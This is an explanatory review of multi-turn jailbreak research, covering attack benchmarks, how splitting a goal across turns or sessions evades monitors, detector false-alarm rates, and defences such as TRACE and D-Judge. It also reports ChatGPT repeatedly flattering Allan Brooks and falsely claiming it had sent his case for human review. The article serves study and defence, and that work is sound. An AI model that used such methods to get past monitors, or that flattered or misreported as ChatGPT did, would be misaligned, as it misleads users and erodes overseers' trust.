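One foot-in-the-door attack on GPT-4o succeeds on 86.8% of harmful goals according to the attack's own judge, but on only 17.6% when three judges have to agree. Both figures come from MT-JailBench (Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), which tested five well-known attacks on the same 159 goals: Crescendo, the foot-in-the-door attack, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. All five are programs that write the user's messages. The researchers first ran each program with its original settings, then tested the effects of limiting the number of tries and of using a stricter standard for success.

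### How many tries the attacker gets

When a model refuses, an attack program can rephrase its last message, go back to an earlier turn or start a new conversation. With the original settings, the programs could have up to 50 exchanges with the model per goal. Stricter limits allowed them at most ten, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. Under these limits, ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, or from 103 goals to 49.

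Extra tries raise the success rate even if the model is no easier to jailbreak. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose the maths tutor gives away the answer in one conversation out of ten. A pupil who opens ten new chats has about a 65% chance of getting the answer at least once, even though the tutor is equally careful each time. With real attacks, the success rate usually rises more slowly over repeated tries, because some goals are much harder than others and extra tries help little with the harder ones.

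The smaller budget removes much of this advantage. On GPT-4o and GPT-5, it lowered the success rates of ActorBreaker, X-Teaming and Chain of Attack by 12 to 35 percentage points each. Zhang and colleagues note that these three programs depend on changing approach, restarting or backtracking. Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door attack lost at most 7.5 points on any of the four models tested. Crescendo gained five points, or eight goals, on GPT-4o. A smaller budget can hardly help an attacker, so this gain is probably due to chance, and other differences of a few points could be too.

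The lower success rates aren't necessarily more realistic, because a jailbreaker can open as many new chats as they like, at least until the company suspends their account. Allowing each attack the same number of attempts is the fair way to compare them, but a generous limit may be closer to what a determined jailbreaker has.

### Who decides whether it worked

The foot-in-the-door attack and Chain of Attack came with judges that answer yes or no, and the other three attacks used a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues rescored the conversations from the larger-budget runs, counting a success only if both yes-or-no judges and a five-point judge agreed. Under this stricter count, the foot-in-the-door attack fell from 138 successful goals to 28 on GPT-4o. Chain of Attack lost 43 points, while Crescendo lost 9.

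The gap is so large because multi-turn jailbreaks produce many borderline results, such as when the assistant gives useful information before finally refusing, and these two yes-or-no judges count more of them as successes.

Requiring all three judges to agree removes successes that only a lenient judge would accept, but it also discards some real ones. If each judge recognises 90% of real successes and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept only 73% of them. The original judge may also have cut some conversations short. A program that stops as soon as its judge reports success can end with a half-finished answer, which it would have had to improve under a stricter judge. The 17.6% therefore describes the replies this attack obtained, and the same attack might do better if a stricter judge guided it.

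The table gives the success rates on two of the models, in per cent.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-4o, smaller budget | GPT-4o, three judges | GPT-4o, both controls | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 81.1 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 10.7 |
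| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 25.2 |

With both controls, the best attack succeeded 67.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 25.2% on GPT-5. Chain of Attack had the highest success rate on both models with the original settings, but came third on both once the conditions were equal.

GPT-5 resisted all five attacks better than GPT-4o, whichever settings the researchers used. The size of the improvement is less certain. With both controls, the success rate was 49 percentage points lower on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o for Crescendo and 35 points lower for X-Teaming.

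Even a 25.2% success rate means that one attack alone achieved 40 of the 159 goals. Someone who could switch between all five attacks would achieve at least those 40 and probably more, since the attacks may not all fail on the same goals. But both models are now old, as GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025.

### What the conversation adds

A multi-turn attack may have a high success rate even when a single request would have worked. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the same final requests with and without the preceding conversation. Their comparison covers seven models, with 1,000 conversations about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content.

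| Model | Illegal activities, request alone | Illegal activities, with conversation | Offensive content, request alone | Offensive content, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
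| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For illegal activities, the conversation made all five GPT models more likely to comply. Compliance rose most for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, by over 30 percentage points. GPT-4o mini would have seemed almost perfectly safe on these subjects to a developer who tested it only on single prompts, since it complied with just 7 of the 1,000 requests when they came alone. It complied with 335 when they came at the end of a conversation.

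For offensive content, the conversation raised the success rate on three GPT models by 6–10 points and lowered it on GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini by 8 and 11 points. All five complied with most of these requests even without a conversation, so there were fewer refusals to overcome. While preparing the test, Kumarappan and Mujoo noticed that more mentions of a sensitive topic led to more refusals. That might explain why earlier turns sometimes lower the success rate, although they didn't test this in the main experiment.

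Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 13 of the 1,000 requests about illegal activities when they were sent alone and with 2 when they followed a conversation. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that it judges each request independently of what came before. But they couldn't inspect the model, and every conversation followed one of two fixed scripts that didn't react to its replies. A fixed script is easier to resist than an attacker who adapts. The automated attack by Wei, Lee and Erichson, which adapts, succeeded on at least 13.8% of goals with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

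The judge in this test was another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. It agreed with human raters 98% of the time, or 0.82 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, so judge bias is unlikely to explain a 30-point difference.

Other evidence suggests that attackers don't always need a multi-turn conversation. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that successful human jailbreak conversations, condensed into a single prompt, still worked 68.2–85.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 59.2–63.1% on Llama-3-70B, compared with 71.5% and 67.0% for the original conversations. The paper's headline gain of 17.5 points on GPT-4o comes from taking the best of three condensed versions, so it compares three attempts with one. If only replies with the maximum harmfulness score count as successes, two of the three versions did worse than the original conversations on GPT-4o.

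This weakens the idea that a model has to be worn down turn by turn, as did the earlier finding that many attacks needed only their last few messages. But the condensed prompts all came from conversations that had already succeeded, so the professional testers may still have needed the early turns to work out what to ask.

Comparisons that point the other way also have problems. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that some kinds of request that look safe in single-prompt tests are much more likely to succeed over several turns. But their single prompts and conversations came from different methods, so the two differ in more than the number of turns. The high success rates on their collection of 10,389 conversations are also partly a result of selection, because they generated many candidates and kept those that worked on several models.

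Ha and colleagues cite an often-repeated finding that, against specially defended models, people succeed over 70% of the time in conversation while automated single prompts succeed less than 10% of the time. This gap can't be credited to conversation alone, because it also reflects the difference between skilled people and programs. Kumarappan and Mujoo's test better isolates the effect of conversation because it keeps the final request the same, and it shows a large effect on some older models and almost none on others.

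### Jailbreaks outside the laboratory

All these tests start from a list of harmful goals. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) instead examines what people actually type. It combines 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Most came from general chat services, and some from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their wildest chats, and from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

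The researchers used software to score how toxic the messages in 2.2 million conversations were, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's scores passed 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did. This gave 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks.

Dividing one by the total would give a success rate of 33%, but this would mean very little. The definition deliberately excludes the user's intent, so a writer who asks for an insulting villain and gets one can count as a successful jailbreaker. Dangerous instructions needn't contain offensive words, so a polite conversation that ends with instructions for a weapon can be classified as normal. Grooming usually looks like this, so the study probably misses much of it.

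The researchers' main question was whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary chats. They measured features such as variety of vocabulary, readability and how easily software could compress or predict the text, using a sample of about 104,000 conversations. To compare two groups, they used Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Here X is the measurement for a message drawn at random from one group, and Y is the measurement for a message drawn at random from the other. A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means the first group always does. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, where δ was 0.20. At that value, a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary one in about 60% of pairs.

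Creo and colleagues conclude that human jailbreakers seem to have reached a ceiling, and they question the common view that jailbreaking is an arms race. Their measurements support a narrower claim, that people jailbreak models in ordinary language, because they cover only how complicated the wording is and not the plan behind it. The five messages that got the answer out of the maths tutor would score as very simple, although the pupil chose their order carefully.

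The study also found that assistants' replies became less toxic while the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same. This result comes from WildChat, the only collection that covers a long enough period, and consists mainly of a single drop in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The drop is a good example of how quickly a new version can change a model's behaviour, but these models are several generations old, and toxicity is a poor measure of whether an assistant resists patient manipulation.

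### Bare models and finished products

Developers can test either the bare model or the finished product, with its system prompt and any filters. If an attack gets harmful replies from the bare model on 25% of goals and a filter blocks 80% of those replies, the user sees a harmful reply on 5% of goals. Developers can't assume the filter will block the same share as it did in another test, though, because a conversation that misleads the model may also mislead the filter.

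Outside researchers often can't tell whether they are testing a model alone or a model with added safeguards, because they reach commercial models through the developer's programming interface and see only the replies. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results for commercial models may partly reflect safeguards such as GPT-5's safety classifiers. The 25.2% rate on GPT-5 may therefore be lower than the rate for the model alone. It also doesn't measure ChatGPT, which may have further protections.

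OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests of the company's newest flagship model without the safeguards that protect the public product. In the multi-turn test, automated attackers change their strategy in response to the model's answers. OpenAI did not use these attackers in training, so the model couldn't have learned to recognise them there.

The result is the share of cases in which the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, for different values of n. This standard is demanding, because a model that withstands 95% of independent attempts would withstand 20 in a row only 36% of the time. It is also close to what matters in practice, since a jailbreaker needs to succeed only once.

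OpenAI shows the results in a chart and says in the text only that they improve on earlier models. In his commentary *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing a worst-case rate that is better than before but still "far from 100%". He concludes that a determined person can jailbreak the model and that OpenAI is relying on outside monitoring to catch them. This is his interpretation, and the chart covers the bare model, so it doesn't show how often people get harmful material from ChatGPT.

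OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. This rate covers the whole set of tests, so it can't be used as a multi-turn rate. Comparisons with older models can also be unfair. OpenAI produced one group of fixed prompts using programs told to jailbreak its past models, so those models were bound to do badly. The adaptive multi-turn attackers are a fairer test in this respect because they respond to whichever model they face.

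OpenAI also simulates long conversations with difficult users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and it reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three. The score is the share of the assistant's messages that follow OpenAI's policies. A conversation with 19 safe replies and a harmful last one would therefore score 95%, though a jailbreak test would count it as a success for the attacker.

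The system card contains one result for a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, estimated that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Prompt injections don't involve a user gradually persuading the model, so this figure doesn't measure how often grooming succeeds.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations and failed less often in a new set of multi-turn tests about elections. In both single prompts and conversations, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. The same model can therefore be safer in one product than in another, although the comparison covered only the effect of the instructions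 and not that of any filters.

Results for different Claude models may not be directly comparable. Before releasing Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated part of its multi-turn tests to keep up with new methods of attack, so an unchanged score could mean that a model has improved on a harder test. Safeguards can also differ between versions of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two versions of one model, with additional protections for Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

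None of these tests gives a multi-turn success rate for Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4. In 2026, Wei, Lee and Erichson independently measured rates of 13.8–46.5%. These are more current than the rates in MT-JailBench, but the four models tested included no version of Claude and neither OpenAI's nor Google's flagship. The attacks also stopped after five turns, while Mindgard took about 25 turns to get dangerous instructions from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

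## Why the manipulation is hard to detect

Many companies train models to refuse and also run a monitor, software that checks live conversations for misuse and can block a reply or alert staff. Unlike the judge in an experiment, a monitor isn't given a specific forbidden goal to look for, and most of the conversations it checks are innocent.

### How much the monitor reads

In *SoK*, Li and colleagues sort monitors by how much text they read. A turn-level monitor reads the current message or reply, perhaps with a little surrounding text. A session-level monitor reads one whole conversation. A cross-session monitor links several conversations, or several versions of the same one.

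If the pupil who wants the maths tutor to solve 3x + 7 = 22 writes "just tell me what x is", a turn-level monitor can detect the attempt from that message alone. Asking the tutor to tidy one line after another is harder to detect, because the last message is only a request to tidy a line. Without the earlier turns, the monitor may find x = 5 in the reply but can't determine whether the tutor gave the answer away or confirmed one that the pupil had already found.

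Now suppose the pupil gets as far as 3x = 15, then opens a new chat and asks how many threes make 15. The second chat looks like times-table practice, and the tutor breaks no rule in either chat. Only someone who reads both can see that the pupil now has the answer to the equation.

Li and colleagues estimated the minimum a monitor would have to read to expose each of 45 published jailbreak methods. Six require only a single turn, 28 require the full session, and 11 require linked sessions or branches. A session-level monitor could therefore expose 34 of the 45 in principle. The researchers ran no detector to check this, and the categories are rough. One table puts Crescendo at the session level for its gradual build-up and at the turn level for how it adapts its strategy. The count covers only published methods, which may differ from what jailbreakers do.

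A monitor that reads the whole session doesn't have to wait for it to end. Li and colleagues suggest that it could update its risk estimate after every turn and trigger a review once the evidence passes a threshold. So for most known methods, a company can fix this problem by giving the monitor the transcript. Linking sessions is harder, because the company has to store and compare people's conversations, and a jailbreaker can use several accounts.

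### Same words, different purposes

A monitor that reads everything still has to work out what the user wants. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) gives the example of someone asking which documents can verify a person's identity. The question could come from a notary preparing a client for a signing or from someone planning an impersonation. A nurse, a novelist and a poisoner might all ask about a lethal dose. If their messages are identical, software that reads only the messages cannot tell them apart.

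When a model misjudges an honest user's intent, it may refuse a legitimate request. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports a survey in which 66.3% of 95 respondents said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The survey relied on users' memories of over-refusal, so it doesn't show how often any particular filter makes a mistake.

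A model could ask about the purpose of a request before refusing it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that both users and mental health professionals wanted this in conversations about mental health, where clinicians would normally explore the reasons behind a request. Asking helps an honest person whose first message was unclear, but an attacker can lie about the purpose.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the dependence on intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how its reasoning model o3 answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics in full but refused a blunter wording that asked for the same information. Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to judge its own reply instead of sorting requests into acceptable and unacceptable. During training, each reply earns a reward of

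$$r = h \cdot s$$

where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. With made-up scores, a complete but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, so it earns nothing. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. A reply that gives safe general information and suggests a qualified professional might earn 0.6, so training favours it. In a comparison where only the type of safety training differed, this method made replies to ambiguous requests safer, while safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same.

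The method still depends on intent in two ways. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information itself would be allowed, so a user who hides the plan can get more than one who admits it. The policy also has to draw a line between an overview and usable detail. For example, it allows a broad overview of car thieves' methods. The model could safely say much more if only car owners asked, but even the overview might be too much if all the users were thieves. The line therefore reflects a guess about who asks in general, not about the particular user.

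Partial answers can also be unsafe in themselves. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 tasks in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions and gave them to 20 models. They measured both the average safety of the replies and the share of tasks on which a model was safe in all three versions:

$$\text{Triplet safety} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i^{\text{harmless}}\, S_i^{\text{ambiguous}}\, S_i^{\text{malicious}}$$

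Here N is the number of tasks, and each S is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. Suppose two models each answer three versions of three tasks, and both have the same average safety, with six safe replies out of nine. If one model fails all three versions of a single task, its triplet safety is 2/3, while if the other fails the ambiguous version of every task, its triplet safety is 0. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe across all three versions of a task more often.

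On the ambiguous requests, small changes of wording could turn a safe reply into an unsafe one. General answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions. Replies that replaced the request with a safer task did much better. Similarly, a tutor who tells a pupil to subtract 7 from 22 and divide by 3 gives away the whole solution without stating the final number. The tutor could instead solve a different equation in full, such as 2x + 3 = 11, and leave the pupil's own equation alone.

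Uppaal and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the replies, including its own. Their harmless and malicious prompts also make the purpose clear, so the test shows whether models respond well to an obvious intention, which is easier to recognise than a hidden one. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, Wang, Sycara and Xie found that users can exploit this style of training by feigning harmless intentions over several turns.

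Unverifiable intent will probably outlast the other obstacles to detection, because better software can't recover information that isn't in the text. But users with different goals often begin to send different messages at some point. A nurse needs to know the highest safe dose and has little use for advice on concealing an overdose. A longer conversation gives the monitor more chances to detect such a difference.

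### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are attacks, and that its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations.

| | Attacks | Innocent conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
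| No alarm | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

where p is the share of conversations that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches and f is the share of innocent conversations that it flags. If f stayed at 1% but attacks were ten times as common, about 48% of the alarms would be real. If attacks stayed at one in a thousand, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of innocent conversations for half of its alarms to be real.

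A laboratory test can hide this problem. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 innocent conversations, the same detector would raise 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so almost 99% of its alarms would be real. That share would be much lower in real traffic, where attacks are far rarer.

Long conversations add to the false alarms if the detector makes a separate decision on every turn. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per turn and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm over 40 turns is

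$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{40} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18%. If all the innocent conversations in the example were that long, the detector would flag more than 180,000 of them. Real errors are rarely independent. A detector that misreads one page of a crime novel will probably misread the next, so the false alarms will cluster in fewer conversations. The true share would then lie somewhere between 0.5% and 18%.

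How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Automatically suspending every flagged account would punish users for about eleven innocent conversations for each attack caught, which is a strong argument against doing it. But if an alarm only leads to a closer look, the detector is still useful, because it narrows a million conversations to about 11,000 and raises the share of attacks from one in 1,000 to one in 12.

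### Drift without an attacker

A monitor that looks for gradual changes in a model's behaviour may also flag ordinary conversations, because they can change it too. In simulated therapy conversations, three open models moved away from their default character although no one was attempting a jailbreak.

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, is well documented. His conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025 began with a question about pi and ran to more than a million words. According to Toronto Life, ChatGPT told him after only 36 messages that he had "pierced the veil". Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. He repeatedly asked whether this was real, and Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues note that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times.

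Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that safety classifiers OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

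Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT looks like grooming. Each claim built on the one before, and ChatGPT agreed to things it would probably have questioned in a new chat. But Brooks wanted to know whether his discovery was real, not to get past a refusal, and the conversation harmed him. A monitor that treated all drift as an attack might have locked him out of his account when he needed help.

The case also shows that drift can leave obvious traces. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was there but was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". On that account, the main failure came after detection. OpenAI replied that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the model responds to people in distress. The percentages would be more informative alongside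 figures for ordinary chats. If the same classifiers found constant agreement in, say, 60% of messages there, 85% would be a much weaker warning.

When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it claimed to have sent the case to OpenAI for human review. Adler confirmed with the company that ChatGPT had no way of doing this. ChatGPT also had no access to any flags raised by automatic systems. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, which answered with generic advice, such as how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

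*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 real cases of similar conversations. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says that such conversations can spin out of control as the chatbot amplifies the user's distorted beliefs. Nineteen cases can't show how common this is, but they are enough to show that a monitor needs more evidence than drift to conclude that someone is attacking the model. Drift may still be a good reason to intervene, if the intervention suits a user in trouble as well as a jailbreaker.

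### Can a useful assistant hold firm?

Grooming works through context and gaslighting works through correction, and a good assistant has to respond to both. An editor that forgot a novel's plot after each message would be useless, as would a programming assistant that insisted on its own mistakes. The problem can therefore seem unsolvable, because the user controls much of the context and a useful model's replies depend on it, which suggests that the user can eventually obtain any reply.

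The conclusion doesn't follow. A model can respond to context on most subjects without letting context decide everything. In the notation used earlier, M is the model, q is the user's message and H is the history of the conversation. Firmness requires only that

$$M(q \mid H) = \text{refusal} \quad \text{for all } q \in F \text{ and all } H$$

where F is a small set of requests that no user's explanation should justify, such as requests for working instructions for a weapon capable of mass killing. For requests outside F, the reply can vary with H as much as usefulness demands. People work this way too. A bank clerk may change an appointment, accept that the bank misspelt a name and listen to a long story, and still not read out another customer's PIN.

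Similarly, if the pupil shows the tutor that it has subtracted wrongly, the tutor should correct the calculation. But this doesn't give the pupil authority over the hints-only rule, however many mistakes the tutor has made.

Developers already set limits by subject and severity. In the training that Yuan and colleagues describe, each category of request has its own safety rules, and severe violations reduce the reward more than minor ones. Current models also hold some positions more firmly than others, as the 25-turn test of persistent disagreement showed with facts and stereotypes.

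The model still has to recognise that a request belongs to F, and grooming can disguise it, just as the request for x became a request to tidy a line. The model should find this easier if it considers what its reply would enable, not just how the user describes the request, but that judgment can also be wrong. It may fail completely when someone splits the goal into individually harmless pieces.

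F also has to stay small. Yuan and colleagues give a ban on all virology questions as an example of an overly conservative rule, since it would block students and doctors as well as attackers. Much of medicine and computer security has to stay outside F. In those fields the argument for impossibility is partly right, because if a truthful explanation should get a nurse or a security tester a fuller answer, the same explanation will sometimes work for a liar.

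## Defences and what they cost

A company can defend against manipulative conversations by training the model to examine the conversation before answering, changing or blocking the reply before it reaches the user, monitoring the model's internal computations for warning signs, or restricting the user's account. Each of these defences takes computing time, delays replies or leads to refusals of honest requests.

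### Training a model to review the conversation

*TRACE* trains a model to assess the whole transcript before each reply. In a note the user doesn't see, the model first lists any signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as gradual escalation, claims of authority and fictional framing. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the conversation and for a hostile one, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score, which determines how it replies.

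| Score | Conversation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Full answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless | Full answer |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, but the latest request is still safe to answer | Limited answer |
| 4 | Disguised request for harmful content | Refusal or safer alternative |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Refusal or safer alternative |

Suppose the maths tutor used this scheme and treated the final answer as harmful content. The pupil's first three turns would probably score 1. The fourth, in which the pupil asks for the next line without doing any work, might score 3, so the tutor would give a smaller hint. The request to tidy 3x ÷ 3 = 15 ÷ 3 should score 4, because any natural answer would reveal x.

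To create training data, the researchers ran five automated attacks on three models and collected 4,000 conversations about 300 harmful goals. They reserved 120 of the goals for testing. They also added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 about sensitive but legitimate subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a model note for each point where the assistant had to reply, so the examples included many unfinished conversations.

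Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate these notes and replies, then practised by writing eight attempts at each example. The training scored attempt i as

$$A_i = 0.3\,(R^{\text{score}}_i - \bar{R}^{\text{score}}) + 0.5\,(R^{\text{reply}}_i - \bar{R}^{\text{reply}}) + 0.2\,(R^{\text{signs}}_i - \bar{R}^{\text{signs}})$$

where a bar marks the average over the eight attempts. Attempts with a positive total became more likely. The three rewards cover the risk score, the reply and the list of signs. A correct risk score earns 1 point. A score that is one too high loses 0.2 and one that is one too low loses 0.4, so missing danger costs more than excessive suspicion. For requests that deserve a full answer, however, a flat refusal loses as many points as a harmful reply.

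Seven automated multi-turn attacks succeeded against the *TRACE* model an average of 14.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the same model without the training. Against the best of six rival defences, another reasoning method called STAIR, they succeeded 31.4% of the time. STAIR also refused many honest users, fully answering only 53.1% of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 93.3% for the *TRACE* model and 93.0% for the untrained model.

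The training did not include two of the seven attacks, which succeeded against the model on 20.0% and 19.2% of goals. The second attack succeeded against STAIR on 20.0% of goals, or one more goal out of 120. The model's advantage on unfamiliar attacks may therefore be smaller than the averages suggest.

The over-refusal tests used single prompts, so they don't show how the model treats a nurse or novelist who discusses a sensitive subject for ten turns. Some evidence from ordinary multi-turn conversations is reassuring, since the model almost never reported signs of manipulation in them. In attacks, it reported such signs on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns.

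The same training lowered the attacks' average success rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. Both models have about 8 billion weights and resisted these attacks poorly before the training. A leading assistant with better safety training has less room to improve, so the method might help it much less.

The private note adds an average of 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 during attacks. The training had little effect on most ability tests, and the school mathematics score fell from 81.1% to 79.6%.

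The attack programs generally adapted to the model's replies, but their creators hadn't designed them to get past this defence. The researchers warn that someone who knows the note's format could try to manipulate the note or use tactics outside the 11 listed signs. Gaslighting may be one such tactic, because none of the signs specifically covers false claims about what the model can do or what appeared on the user's screen. The closest sign is using the model's earlier replies or refusals as leverage.

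### Rewriting replies to mislead an attack program

Many attack programs rely on an automated judge to score the progress of each reply towards the forbidden goal. The program keeps rewording its message until the score beats all the earlier ones:

$$s_i > \max(s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Here s_i is the score at turn i. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) exploits this dependence by using a small model to rewrite every reply before the user receives it. The new version sounds more harmful but should mean the same. Another model checks that each version implies the other, and if the check fails, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

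Suppose a pupil has written a program to extract answers from the maths tutor. The tutor's "you could try getting rid of the 7" might become "get rid of the 7". The hint is the same, but the program's judge may wrongly score the firmer wording as progress. The program would then build its next message on a reply that revealed nothing more, or stop as if it had succeeded.

In tests with GPT-4o, the defence lowered the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best of ten other defences, a filter that checks individual turns, lowered it to 40.4%. Gong and colleagues measured success using GPT-4o's original reply when the attack ended, because the rewritten reply would also have misled the judge.

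An attack that stops too early counts as a failure, even if it would have succeeded by continuing. When the researchers let the X-Teaming attack continue after a perfect score, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, still far below the 73.0% without the defence. Warning the judge about rewriting didn't raise the rate above 17.0%. The choice of judge mattered more. In another version of the test, X-Teaming succeeded 6.4% of the time with GPT-4o as its judge and 34.8% with GPT-5.4.

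The rewriting deliberately preserves the meaning of the replies, so a human attacker, who can read them without an automated judge, still receives any dangerous instructions they have persuaded the model to give. More forceful wording might briefly mislead an attacker about their progress, but it wouldn't stop a tester like those behind the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case. Gong and colleagues also expect the defence to fail against prompts that an attacker has already perfected on another model.

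The rewriting slows replies for all users and can make them worse. On a test of general conversation, the average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, although scores on a separate instruction-following test barely changed. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in ordinary conversations, which would add about 2.4 seconds to a 300-token reply.

Rewriting could also make the answer to an honest question about medicine sound more certain than the original, because the rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and hedges. The check on meaning may prevent some of these changes, but neither quality test was designed to detect them.

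### Looking for harmful intent in gradients

Rewriting changes what the attacker sees, while other defences look for signs of an attack inside the model. One such detector, GradSafe, uses gradients, which training normally uses to work out how to adjust a model's weights. It adds a short agreement, such as "Sure", after the user's prompt and calculates how changes to certain weights would affect the model's prediction of that agreement. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector compares each new one with a reference:

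$$S(x) = \cos\left(\nabla_{\theta_S} L(x \oplus t, t),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

Here x is the user's text, t is the agreement, L measures how poorly the model predicts t, θ_S is the selected set of weights and g_unsafe is the average gradient for known harmful prompts. A higher score means a closer match. Computing the score doesn't change the weights.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested whether GradSafe, which was designed for single prompts, also works on dialogue. They scored the user's messages in groups of various sizes and kept the highest score from each conversation. They measured performance by the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random innocent conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

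With groups of three messages, the detector scored 0.98 at distinguishing human-written attacks from innocent conversations generated by another model. Against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, it scored only 0.76. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the generated conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. The generated conversations were mostly short, polite chats about topics like cooking and travel, whereas real users argue, role-play and ask ambiguous questions.

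The table shows the results against real conversations for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

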